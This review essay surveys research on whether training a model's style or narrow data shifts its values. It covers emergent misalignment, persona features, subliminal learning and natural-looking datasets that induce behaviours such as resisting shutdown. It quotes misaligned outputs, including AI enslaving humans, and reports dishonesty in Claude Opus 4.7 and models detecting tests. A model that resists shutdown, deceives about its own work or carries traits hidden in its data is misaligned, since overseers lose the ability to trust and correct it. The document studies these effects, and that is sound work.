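Showing whether wording affects conduct requires an experiment that trains the wording, not just a survey of hedges and gambles, however large. The warmth experiment came close, but its training replies also validated users. Another line of research began with plainly harmful training data and has moved towards data that is unusual mainly in its writing style.

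### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, such as a program that copies a file and then lets anyone alter it, and never mentioned the flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

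The model's answers also changed on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers asked open questions, such as what to do about boredom or an annoying husband, and 20% of the answers were misaligned. For example, the model suggested hiring a hitman and said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same kind of training. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples.

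Training on secure code did not have this effect, but neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, so the insecure code can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Hiding flaws in a user's program seems malicious in a way that supplying them on request does not.

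If a model learns from what its training answers imply about their author, the wording of those answers could matter too. Betley and colleagues again produced emergent misalignment, this time with answers that contained only numbers. They told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the lists, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The misalignment was strongest when a question's format resembled the training examples.

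### Facts rewritten with swear words

The experiment that comes closest to training only style is in a forum post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. The author had a model describe subjects from randomly chosen Wikipedia article titles. Another model rewrote the descriptions with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then rejected any rewrites that insulted the reader, added speculation or disparaged a group of people, which left about 2,000. The author trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these and another on the original descriptions, then asked both copies the questions from the insecure-code study.

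The copy trained on profanity became ruder and less coherent, and its opinions changed as well. When asked for a wish, it once answered that it would like a body so that it could see the things it had read about. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies, such as extreme redistribution of wealth, and justified them by their benefits. Of the 75 answers that an automated judge rated worst, the author seems to have classed 10 as clearly malicious, and classed another 2 as merely selfish. The copy trained on the original descriptions gave no malicious answers. The author thought that all the answers suited the sort of person who swears a lot, and that even the harmful ones resembled an unpleasant human more than the cartoon villain produced by training on insecure code.

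Training on profanity thus seems to have changed more than the model's vocabulary, but the data may have differed in more than style. The author read only 30 of the 2,000 accepted rewrites. If 2% of the 2,000 were hostile as well as profane, a sample of 30 would include no hostile ones about 55% of the time.

The experiment also showed that profanity can distort measurements of misalignment. Most studies of emergent misalignment have another model, the judge, score each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned). In an early trial, the judge gave 10 to a profane but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault, written for a bored user. The author switched to another judge and told it to ignore profanity, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. The new judge gave 0 to a rude offer of help for a bored user, the same score it gave to an answer that demanded help in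 tracking down a woman who had left the speaker.

Such a judge might also mark down a model that told the woman with the savings, "Don't put a damn penny into that restaurant," even though the advice is good. If the author had not read the answers by hand, a change in style would have counted as a change in values.

Swear words could also make the rest of the model's answer more hostile, because profane text may more often continue that way. The author found that ordinary models also gave misaligned answers when told to swear, without any fine-tuning. To test this explanation, the author suggests taking an answer from the profane model up to its first swear word and letting the original model finish it. If the original model became just as hostile, the training might have changed only how often the model swears. Preventing the swearing would then prevent most of the hostility too, which it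 would not do if the training had changed the model's values directly.

### Unpopular tastes and old names for birds

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started from the observation that misaligned models tend to like unpopular music, art and architecture. To test whether the link also works in the other direction, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to answer open questions about taste with unpopular but harmless preferences. On the questions from the insecure-code study, an average of 15.9% of the trained model's answers were misaligned.

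Popular preferences, stated in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular ones caused misalignment even when the training answers were mildly worded and included long explanations. Woodruff found similar results with Qwen 2.5 32B.

These data change what the model says it likes, so they are further from pure style than the profanity is. Mild statements of unpopular taste still had the effect, which suggests that tone was not essential. Woodruff also chose the preferences from those that misaligned models had expressed, so other unpopular tastes might have a weaker effect.

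A reader of Woodruff's post asked whether the model had learned to say evil things or merely unpopular ones, and proposed a test based on career advice. Claude considers "follow your passion" poor advice, an unpopular but well-meant opinion. Advice against following one's passion would suggest that the trained model had learned to say unpopular things, while advice in favor would suggest that it had learned to give bad advice.

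The archaic bird names that Marks and colleagues discuss are closer to a change of wording, because an old name and a modern one can refer to the same bird. But an old name also suggests when its author lived, which would explain why the trained model gave the number of American states as 38, a figure that was correct only between 1876 and 1889. A character from the 1880s might also hold the moral views of that time, but asking for the number of states doesn't test that.

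Training a model to play a historical character would tell us less about wording, because the examples usually change several things at once. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used training answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in the voices of 15 characters. The instructions for Charles Darwin required Victorian prose, hedged speculations and no knowledge of DNA, so a model trained on those answers would learn both the hedging and the ignorance.

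### Inferring the author

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment and the bird names in the same way. They say training on an answer makes the assistant more like the characters who would give it, including in ways that no training example showed.

Each training answer is therefore evidence about its author, and it multiplies the odds of a character by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(answer | that character) ÷ P(answer | usual assistant)

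Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds that the answers come from a coarse, hostile author rather than the usual assistant start at 1 to 1,000. The hostile author swears in 50% of answers and the assistant in 0.1%. One profane answer multiplies the odds by 500, to 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. Real training changes a model gradually and does not literally perform this calculation.

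The examples could also have come from a good-natured person who swears. Such a person would be even more likely than a hostile one to write accurate, helpful descriptions full of profanity, which could be why the model became rude but mostly harmless. However, the examples only showed how this person describes seed vaults and similar subjects, not what they would say about an annoying husband. The model had to fill that in from what it had learned about people who write this way.

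The same reasoning explains why training on insecure code did little harm when the user had asked for it. Someone who does as asked reveals little about their character. Marks and colleagues describe a remedy based on this, *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. If their account is right, a model trained to swear only for users who ask should learn to swear on request without becoming hostile. In the profanity experiment, the prompts only asked the model to describe a subject, so the swearing looked like the author's own choice.

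A model learns its associations from text, which includes fiction and prejudice, so they need not be true of real people. The planned follow-up to the profanity post was to repeat the experiment with African American Vernacular English and autistic speech patterns. If the model's training text portrays people who speak in these ways unfairly, training it on their speech could make its behaviour match the stereotype. Any such change would not be evidence about the actual speakers.

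The account may also become less accurate as training methods change. Anthropic notes that models with longer and more intensive post-training might behave less like the characters they learned in pretraining. All the experiments above used brief fine-tuning, so they don't show how much a style would change a model's conduct over full reinforcement learning.

### What happens inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They compared the model before and after training on bad advice or insecure code. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, strengthened each in the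 original GPT-4o, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

The most powerful of these responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the trained versions. This fits the persona account, in which a model can get better at predicting bad advice by strengthening a character it has already learned, one who would give such advice, and that character then affects its answers on other subjects.

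Several of the other features concern tone, including sarcasm, understatement and scathing reviews. Strengthening the feature for sarcasm and satire made GPT-4o give more false answers. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase false answers. The sarcasm result is direct evidence that a feature connected with tone can also affect behavior. But sarcastic speakers often say the opposite of the truth, so this link is much less surprising than one between false answers and a word like "underscore" would be.

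In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a reckless character in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, first describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then as carefully cautious. Because the wording of the answers stayed the same, any difference in the model's activity came from the description. The differences were similar for advice on four subjects, including code. Together they formed a *subspace*, a small set of directions in the model's activity.

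Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activity throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless subspace to the model that hadn't been fine-tuned on bad advice produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The model evidently represented recklessness before the bad training, and that representation can cause misalignment.

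The fall in misalignment to 0% is less informative than it looks, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. Removing the subspace may therefore have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all, rather than stopping the effects of that training from spreading to other subjects. The narrow score can't settle which happened, because it comes from the same ratings as the misalignment rate. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, misalignment fell by just 36%.

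Another of Nadaf's results counts against the idea that apparent intent matters. This model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose. Betley and colleagues found the reverse. A measurement of the first training step showed the expected effect of intent, but it was small. Nadaf tested only one model, and the effect may only become visible in larger ones.

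### Whether unusual data simply disturb the model

A simpler explanation is that any sufficiently strange training weakens a model's earlier safety training, whatever the training text implies about its author. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025), another forum post, gives an example. Bostock trained GPT-4.1 Nano on 200 correct and harmless answers about excrement, such as advice to buy a litter box for a new cat. The model then gave occasional harmful answers, including a stated wish to hack into government systems and a suggestion to mix household cleaning products. Training on ordinary answers to the same questions did much less harm.

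However, the ordinary answers were also closer to what the model would have written without the training. Bostock measured this with the *loss*, which is higher when the model assigns the training answers a lower probability. The loss started at about 6 for the scatological answers and 3 for the ordinary ones, and fell to about 1 for both, so the scatological training had to change the model more. Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code study, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself cause 1–2% misalignment on these questions.

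One informal test suggests that strangeness alone doesn't explain the misalignment. Another commenter rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, so that a farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The starting loss was even higher, at about 7, but the trained model was less misaligned than Bostock's. The persona account would predict this if mystics seem less malicious than people who bring up excrement for no reason, but a single small run can't establish that account.

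Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, repeated the tests of unpopular taste and scatological answers on Llama 3.1 8B. They generated 1,200 answers from each trained model and had another model score them. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The results depended heavily on the judge and on how the researchers treated scores exactly on these thresholds:

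| Judge and scoring rule | Misaligned after training on unpopular tastes | Misaligned after scatological training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, borderline scores excluded | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, borderline scores included | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, average of likely scores | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, borderline scores excluded | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, borderline scores included | 12.9% | 7.2% |

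All the figures in a column come from the same answers, so the differences are entirely due to scoring. It is therefore risky to compare Woodruff's 15.9% with the 20% for insecure code, or either figure with a result from another study. Comparing two training sets within one study is safer, if the judge isn't biased against the style of one of them, as it was with profanity.

Gupta and colleagues confirm that harmless data can produce some misaligned answers, but they don't establish why. They did not train a model on popular tastes for comparison, and they say they cannot tell from their results whether the cause is a new persona, weakened safety training or a loss of ability. Their averaged rates of misaligned answers are close to the 4.0% they cite from a study of explicitly misaligned code. The model trained on unpopular tastes also failed the coherence test on almost a quarter of its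 answers, which suggests that the training caused considerable general disruption.

Evidence from other models favours a more specific explanation. When Nadaf trained Qwen on equal amounts of good or bad data from four fields, 26.9% of answers were misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the good, so varied fine-tuning alone did little harm. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*) trained two small models on answers written in an evil character. The models expressed harmful intent across many subjects, but their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Training on plain bad advice lowered those scores and caused almost no misalignment. A model's conduct can therefore change broadly without general damage to the model, though training it on an openly evil character is very different from training only its style.

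Wang and colleagues found some support for both the disturbance and persona explanations. After a few steps of training on benign text written by people, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned, which looks like disturbance. Both explanations could be true. For profanity, the persona explanation fits the kind of change well, because the model came to resemble someone who swears. But the profanity evidence is still one forum post about one small model, and one reader did most of the counting of malicious answers.

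### What this means for "delve"

Profanity could change a model's conduct because it suggests an author very different from the usual assistant, but "delve" doesn't suggest such an author. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the usual assistant uses "delve" in 5% of its answers and a hostile author uses it in 1%. Seeing the word in an answer then lowers the odds of a hostile author from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. On the persona account, training a model to write "delve" should not make it malicious, and removing the word from its training data should not make it kinder.

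Training a model to use words like "delve", "tapestry" and "underscore" could still change its other traits, because a text full of them may now be most likely to come from a chatbot. Modern base models have read a good deal of chatbot text, and a commenter on Bostock's post found that one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, could already answer much as a trained assistant would. Training a base model on these words might therefore make it more like a typical chatbot in general, including in how readily it agrees with users. A finished assistant should change much less, since it already writes like a chatbot. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

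Nadaf's measurements give a rough idea of how closely a model connects style with recklessness. Besides the reckless subspace, Nadaf calculated a style subspace from contrasts such as formal and casual writing. The overlap between the two was 0.182, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0016. The model therefore represented a reckless speaker mostly separately from style, but the overlap was over 100 times what chance would produce. Some changes of style could thus affect recklessness, though an overlap in internal activity doesn't show how much behaviour would change.

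Training on deferential phrases is more likely to change a model's values than training on "delve", because those phrases suggest a deferential author. Su and colleagues also trained models on answers written in a sycophantic character, using questions from a single field such as car maintenance. The models then agreed and deferred excessively in other fields too. Those answers contained actual compliance as well as compliant phrases, so the result doesn't show whether the phrases alone would have had this effect.

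If training on such phrases did create a deferential persona, a developer might be able to estimate how far it would spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned five models and found that a persona's frequency on prompts like the training examples often predicted its frequency on other prompts. The relationship also depended on which layers were trained. Unsafe personas spread more to other prompts when training was restricted to earlier layers than when it was restricted to later ones. The effect of the same phrases on conduct could therefore depend on which layers a developer trains.

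## Can the same courteous wording cover different values?

The profanity experiment suggests that training a model's style can change its values, at least when the style points to an unusual author. Ordinary chatbot courtesy doesn't point to any particular author, and several lines of research suggest that models can share it while behaving very differently. The oldest starts from the claim that post-training changes little.

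### How much tuning changes

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. To test it, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples and did not train it on human feedback. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer websites, and the researchers wrote about 200 answers themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. When people compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 prompts with GPT-4's, they preferred the fine-tuned model's answer or saw no significant difference in 43% of cases.

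If an assistant's manner is this easy to teach, a developer could add it to a model with almost any values. The model's safety results are consistent with this. Only 13 of the training examples showed how to turn down a harmful request. The model answered safely on 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but on only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. With only ten such prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Still, a model can evidently learn to write like an assistant and continue to help people who mean harm.

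In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues examined which words tuning changes. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). At each step, they gave the base model the answer so far and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. With Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly ones that open or connect sentences, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". The base model would usually have chosen the same tokens for the facts in an answer.

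This doesn't show that tuning affects only style, because the researchers' "stylistic" tokens include "sorry" and "cannot". Suppose a refusal of 100 tokens departs from the base model's choices only at the first one. By this count, tuning left 99% of the answer unchanged, yet the user gets a refusal instead of instructions. The base model is also given the beginning of the tuned model's answer. If a reply to the woman with the savings begins "You're right that", a base model will probably continue with something good about restaurants, even if it wouldn't have agreed with her on its own. The two models differed most in the first few tokens, which often establish the answer's position.

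Lin and colleagues also got base models to act as assistants without any tuning by putting three sample answers and some general instructions in the prompt. On their tests, the prompted models matched or beat some tuned ones. But the sample answers demonstrated courtesy and caution together. They opened by affirming the user's query and closed with safety disclaimers, and one explained how a detective could get a confession without violating the suspect's rights.

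Later researchers have tried to make the hypothesis more precise. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree, which leaves open how much of alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity for a given model as

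complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on the task, using the model

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a change to the model's weights. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers searched for short ones that worked. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, was enough for strong performance. They also found that a model that has only been pretrained may need a program of megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best scores, and that post-training shortens this program by several orders of magnitude. So post-training changes more than tone, because it makes existing abilities much easier to reach.

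Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the results don't directly concern values. But a change that is small under the definition can still matter. "Always take the user's side" is 27 bytes long, and a model that obeyed it would treat the woman with the savings very differently from one told to correct every mistake. If instructions this short can steer a model either way, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect two equally polite assistants to have the same values.

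### Favourable words and harsh judgements

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues compared what language models say about African Americans with how they judge people who write in African American English. The researchers showed models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, texts in this dialect and in standard American English and asked what sort of person would write them. These prompts never mentioned race. The models associated the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", although the newer models chose mostly favourable words when other prompts named African Americans.

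The models also judged imaginary defendants based only on a text each had supposedly written. On average, they convicted 68.7% of the writers of African American English and 62.1% of the writers of standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8% respectively. Training on human feedback had widened the gap between what the models said openly and how they judged. Raters can easily spot and mark down an insulting statement about a group, but they can't tell from a single answer that a different dialect would have changed the verdict.

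The study shows that a model's favourable statements about a group are poor evidence of how it will treat people in that group. It has no example of a courteous paragraph that ends in a prejudiced verdict, because the models gave these judgements as single words or short labels.

Moral advice can also contain a bias that shows only across many answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2025), gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 people in the US. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When a harmful act would produce a greater benefit, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, meaning they recommended doing nothing more often than the people did.

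In a second study with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether to report a friend's fraud, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet about it. Both answers could be equally kind and well argued, so a reader would have to see both to notice the contradiction.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that these biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. That counts against a strong version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the training that teaches the assistant's manner seems to have changed its moral judgements too. The same training could therefore cause both the manner and the bias, even though a reader can't infer the bias from the manner.

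Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4 in the first and GPT-4o in the second, so their figures may not apply to current models. There is some newer evidence that a model's judgements can depend on who seems to be asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model's answers to contested political questions can shift towards the view most associated with the language of the request. Its willingness to help with some sensitive requests can also depend on which country it infers the user is in. The card includes no tests of English dialects and no figures for the size of these shifts.

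In the same document, Opus 4.8 was about as warm as Anthropic's best recent models in simulated conversations, where warmth meant a positive attitude to the user, even in disagreement. Yet in a test of whether models report honestly on their own programming work, it was dishonest about one-fifth as often as Claude Mythos Preview and one-seventeenth as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6. A user could hardly have predicted such large differences from the models' friendliness. However, Anthropic was testing its own models, and another model rated the warmth, so the results don't show how often each model used courteous phrases.

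### Similar phrasing and similar opinions

Chatbots from different companies often sound alike, which might suggest that they also hold the same opinions. The main evidence for uniformity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as for a slogan or a story, and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical.

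Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Embeddings mix wording, topic and ideas, so two answers to the same request will score as similar even if they disagree. For reference, Jiang and colleagues report similarities between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to *unrelated* requests, but they note that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed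 this threshold two to three times as often, so the new baseline explains only part of the similarity.

How much remains can be estimated roughly. Those figures imply that about 60% of the original pairs pass. Let *s* be the share of pairs that express the same idea, and assume that every one of them passes:

0.60 = *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × (pass rate for different ideas)

If 32% of pairs with different ideas pass the threshold, the share of pairs with the same idea, *s*, is about 0.41. If 20% pass, *s* is 0.50. If some pairs with the same idea fall below the threshold, *s* must be higher. On this estimate, at least four pairs in ten share an idea. But the two figures come from different sets of models, so this estimate is only a guide.

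A more direct method is to classify the ideas themselves. Jiang and colleagues had illustrated the uniformity with metaphors about time, which seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, while a weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared. The models clearly converge on one idea here, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

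"Time is a river" is an idea but hardly an opinion. The study comes closest to measuring opinion in its data on taste, for which 25 people judged each answer or pair of answers. The models' ratings matched people's less well where people disagreed with one another, as if the models were applying a single standard of quality. That could make models reward the same kind of writing, but it doesn't show that they agree about politics, morals or money.

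The same wording can come with very different advice. Two chatbots might tell the woman, "A restaurant can be a rewarding investment, and it's wonderful that you want to support your friend," before one suggests that she put in a tenth of her savings and the other suggests nine-tenths. The embeddings of the two replies would probably be very close. Tests of conduct have found large differences between models that share the general chatbot manner. In the tests by Botas and colleagues, for example, GLM-5.2 deferred to users' beliefs in conversation far more than Claude Fable 5 did. No study covered here has measured both similarity of phrasing and agreement of opinion in the same models, so how closely the two are related is unknown.

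### What models report about themselves

The questionnaire study by Han and colleagues suggests that asking a chatbot whether it flatters people would reveal little, because models' self-reported traits predicted their behaviour in the direction seen in humans about as often as chance. The researchers also compared six base models with their tuned versions. The tuned models rated themselves about one and a half standard deviations more open, half a standard deviation more agreeable and one standard deviation less neurotic. Most of their self-reported traits also varied less when the researchers repeated the questions.

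Post-training gave the models a pleasant and consistent account of their own character, but that account did not predict their behaviour well. Self-reported agreeableness was the best predictor, with 62% of its links to behaviour in the expected direction, and neuroticism was the worst, with 45%. Neither figure differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance. Training can make both these self-descriptions and courteous phrases more common, regardless of how the model behaves.

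The largest Qwen model in that study was an exception, and newer models may be too. Anthropic now scores how well a model's description of itself, especially of its ethical decisions, matches its behaviour. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored higher than earlier Claude models. These scores are hard to compare with the study's results because Han and colleagues gave the questionnaires and the tasks separately, while Anthropic had a judge model rate simulated scenarios as a whole. Opus 4.8 was good at distinguishing most of these simulations from real use, so it might behave more consistently in them than elsewhere. However, Anthropic found only modest changes in behaviour when it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

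### Training data without a visible warning

Even inspecting a model's training data can fail completely to reveal its disposition, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's preference and could answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In one of the original experiments, the rate at which a student chose owls rose from 12% to over 60%.

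The effect appeared in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model, and another team found it in a small Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers carried only a pattern that could affect a closely related model, with no meaning that a reader could have discovered. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't easily check that explanation for the GPT models.

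Lists of numbers would look odd in an assistant's training data, but in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for datasets that look normal and still change a model's behaviour on other subjects. The eight target behaviours included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and writing as if in the nineteenth century. In one of their four methods, a language model writes a description of a dataset, another generates about 150 questions and answers from it, and the researchers fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B on the result. The researchers keep the descriptions whose datasets produce the behaviour while looking natural, and the first model makes small changes to them for the next round.

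The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets. Stronger models that had played no part in the search then scored them again, so that no dataset could pass merely because of the first judge's weaknesses. The researchers kept 6,575. To qualify, a dataset had to raise the rate of the behaviour above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model's rate, and at least three answers had to show the behaviour. This threshold is low, and the effects were often modest. Some disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on the same data.

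A model fine-tuned on one dataset of everyday questions unrelated to distress responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Three versions of GPT-5.6 all failed to pick this side effect from a list of eight. They all missed the target behaviour for 20% of the datasets in the whole collection.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether experts could do better. They gave 25 machine-learning researchers samples from 64 datasets, asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce, and excluded four who failed an attention check. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions. After the study, the team found that many datasets produce more than one of the behaviours, so they changed the scoring to accept any that a dataset produces. The table shows the results under both scoring methods.

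| Answers counted as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target behaviour, as planned | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any behaviour the dataset produces | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The second row makes both the experts and GPT-5.6 Sol look better than they were. About 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more, so always choosing that answer would have scored slightly higher than the experts did. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited, since it usually chose resisting shutdown when it missed the target. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning simply made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, where it used to give disclaimers or stock refusals. Part of this side effect may therefore be the loss of a verbal habit.

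The first row is the better test, and the model's lead is even clearer there. Its 57% means that the datasets often contained a sign of their effects, though most experts missed it. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more Qwen and Llama models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets had significant side effects in all five. Most datasets must therefore work differently from the number lists, perhaps by suggesting a certain kind of author, as in the persona account. The effects of the most surprising datasets carried over less often, at 53%. All this training used the same LoRA recipe, so it is uncertain whether the effects would persist under full fine-tuning.

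### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Ye and colleagues motivate their work with a case from a commercial model. They write that a dataset on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after deployment, and that the data looked like ordinary training data. Their source is Anthropic's document on Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports there that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It doesn't mention when it discovered this or what the training material looked like.

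The case is therefore good evidence that training for one skill can damage honesty elsewhere, though someone who knew that a model was learning to bargain and outwit swindlers might well have worried about its honesty beforehand. Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated vending-machine business, the new model did not show the same misconduct, but it negotiated worse deals and fell for more scams. This suggests that the training had contributed to both the dishonesty and the commercial skill.

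### Ordinary data and ordinary text

A model trained on ordinary-looking data may still produce text that looks unusual. Ye and colleagues detected every side effect by having a judge model read the fine-tuned model's answers, so their collection includes only datasets whose effects were visible in those answers. A simple count of apologies would identify the model that apologises repeatedly under criticism, and a pun revealed the effect on the student model in the cat experiment.

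Ye and colleagues found these effects using prompts chosen to bring them out. They did not test whether the models' text also changed elsewhere, such as whether recipes contained more hedges or fewer thanks. A model could easily sound the same in most conversations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of users ask about self-harm and that a model gives dangerous instructions in 10% of its replies to them. One answer in a thousand would be dangerous, which even a very small total variation distance would allow. Someone who counted polite phrases in a random sample of 500 answers would have about a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. Asking 100 questions about self-harm would almost certainly reveal the problem.
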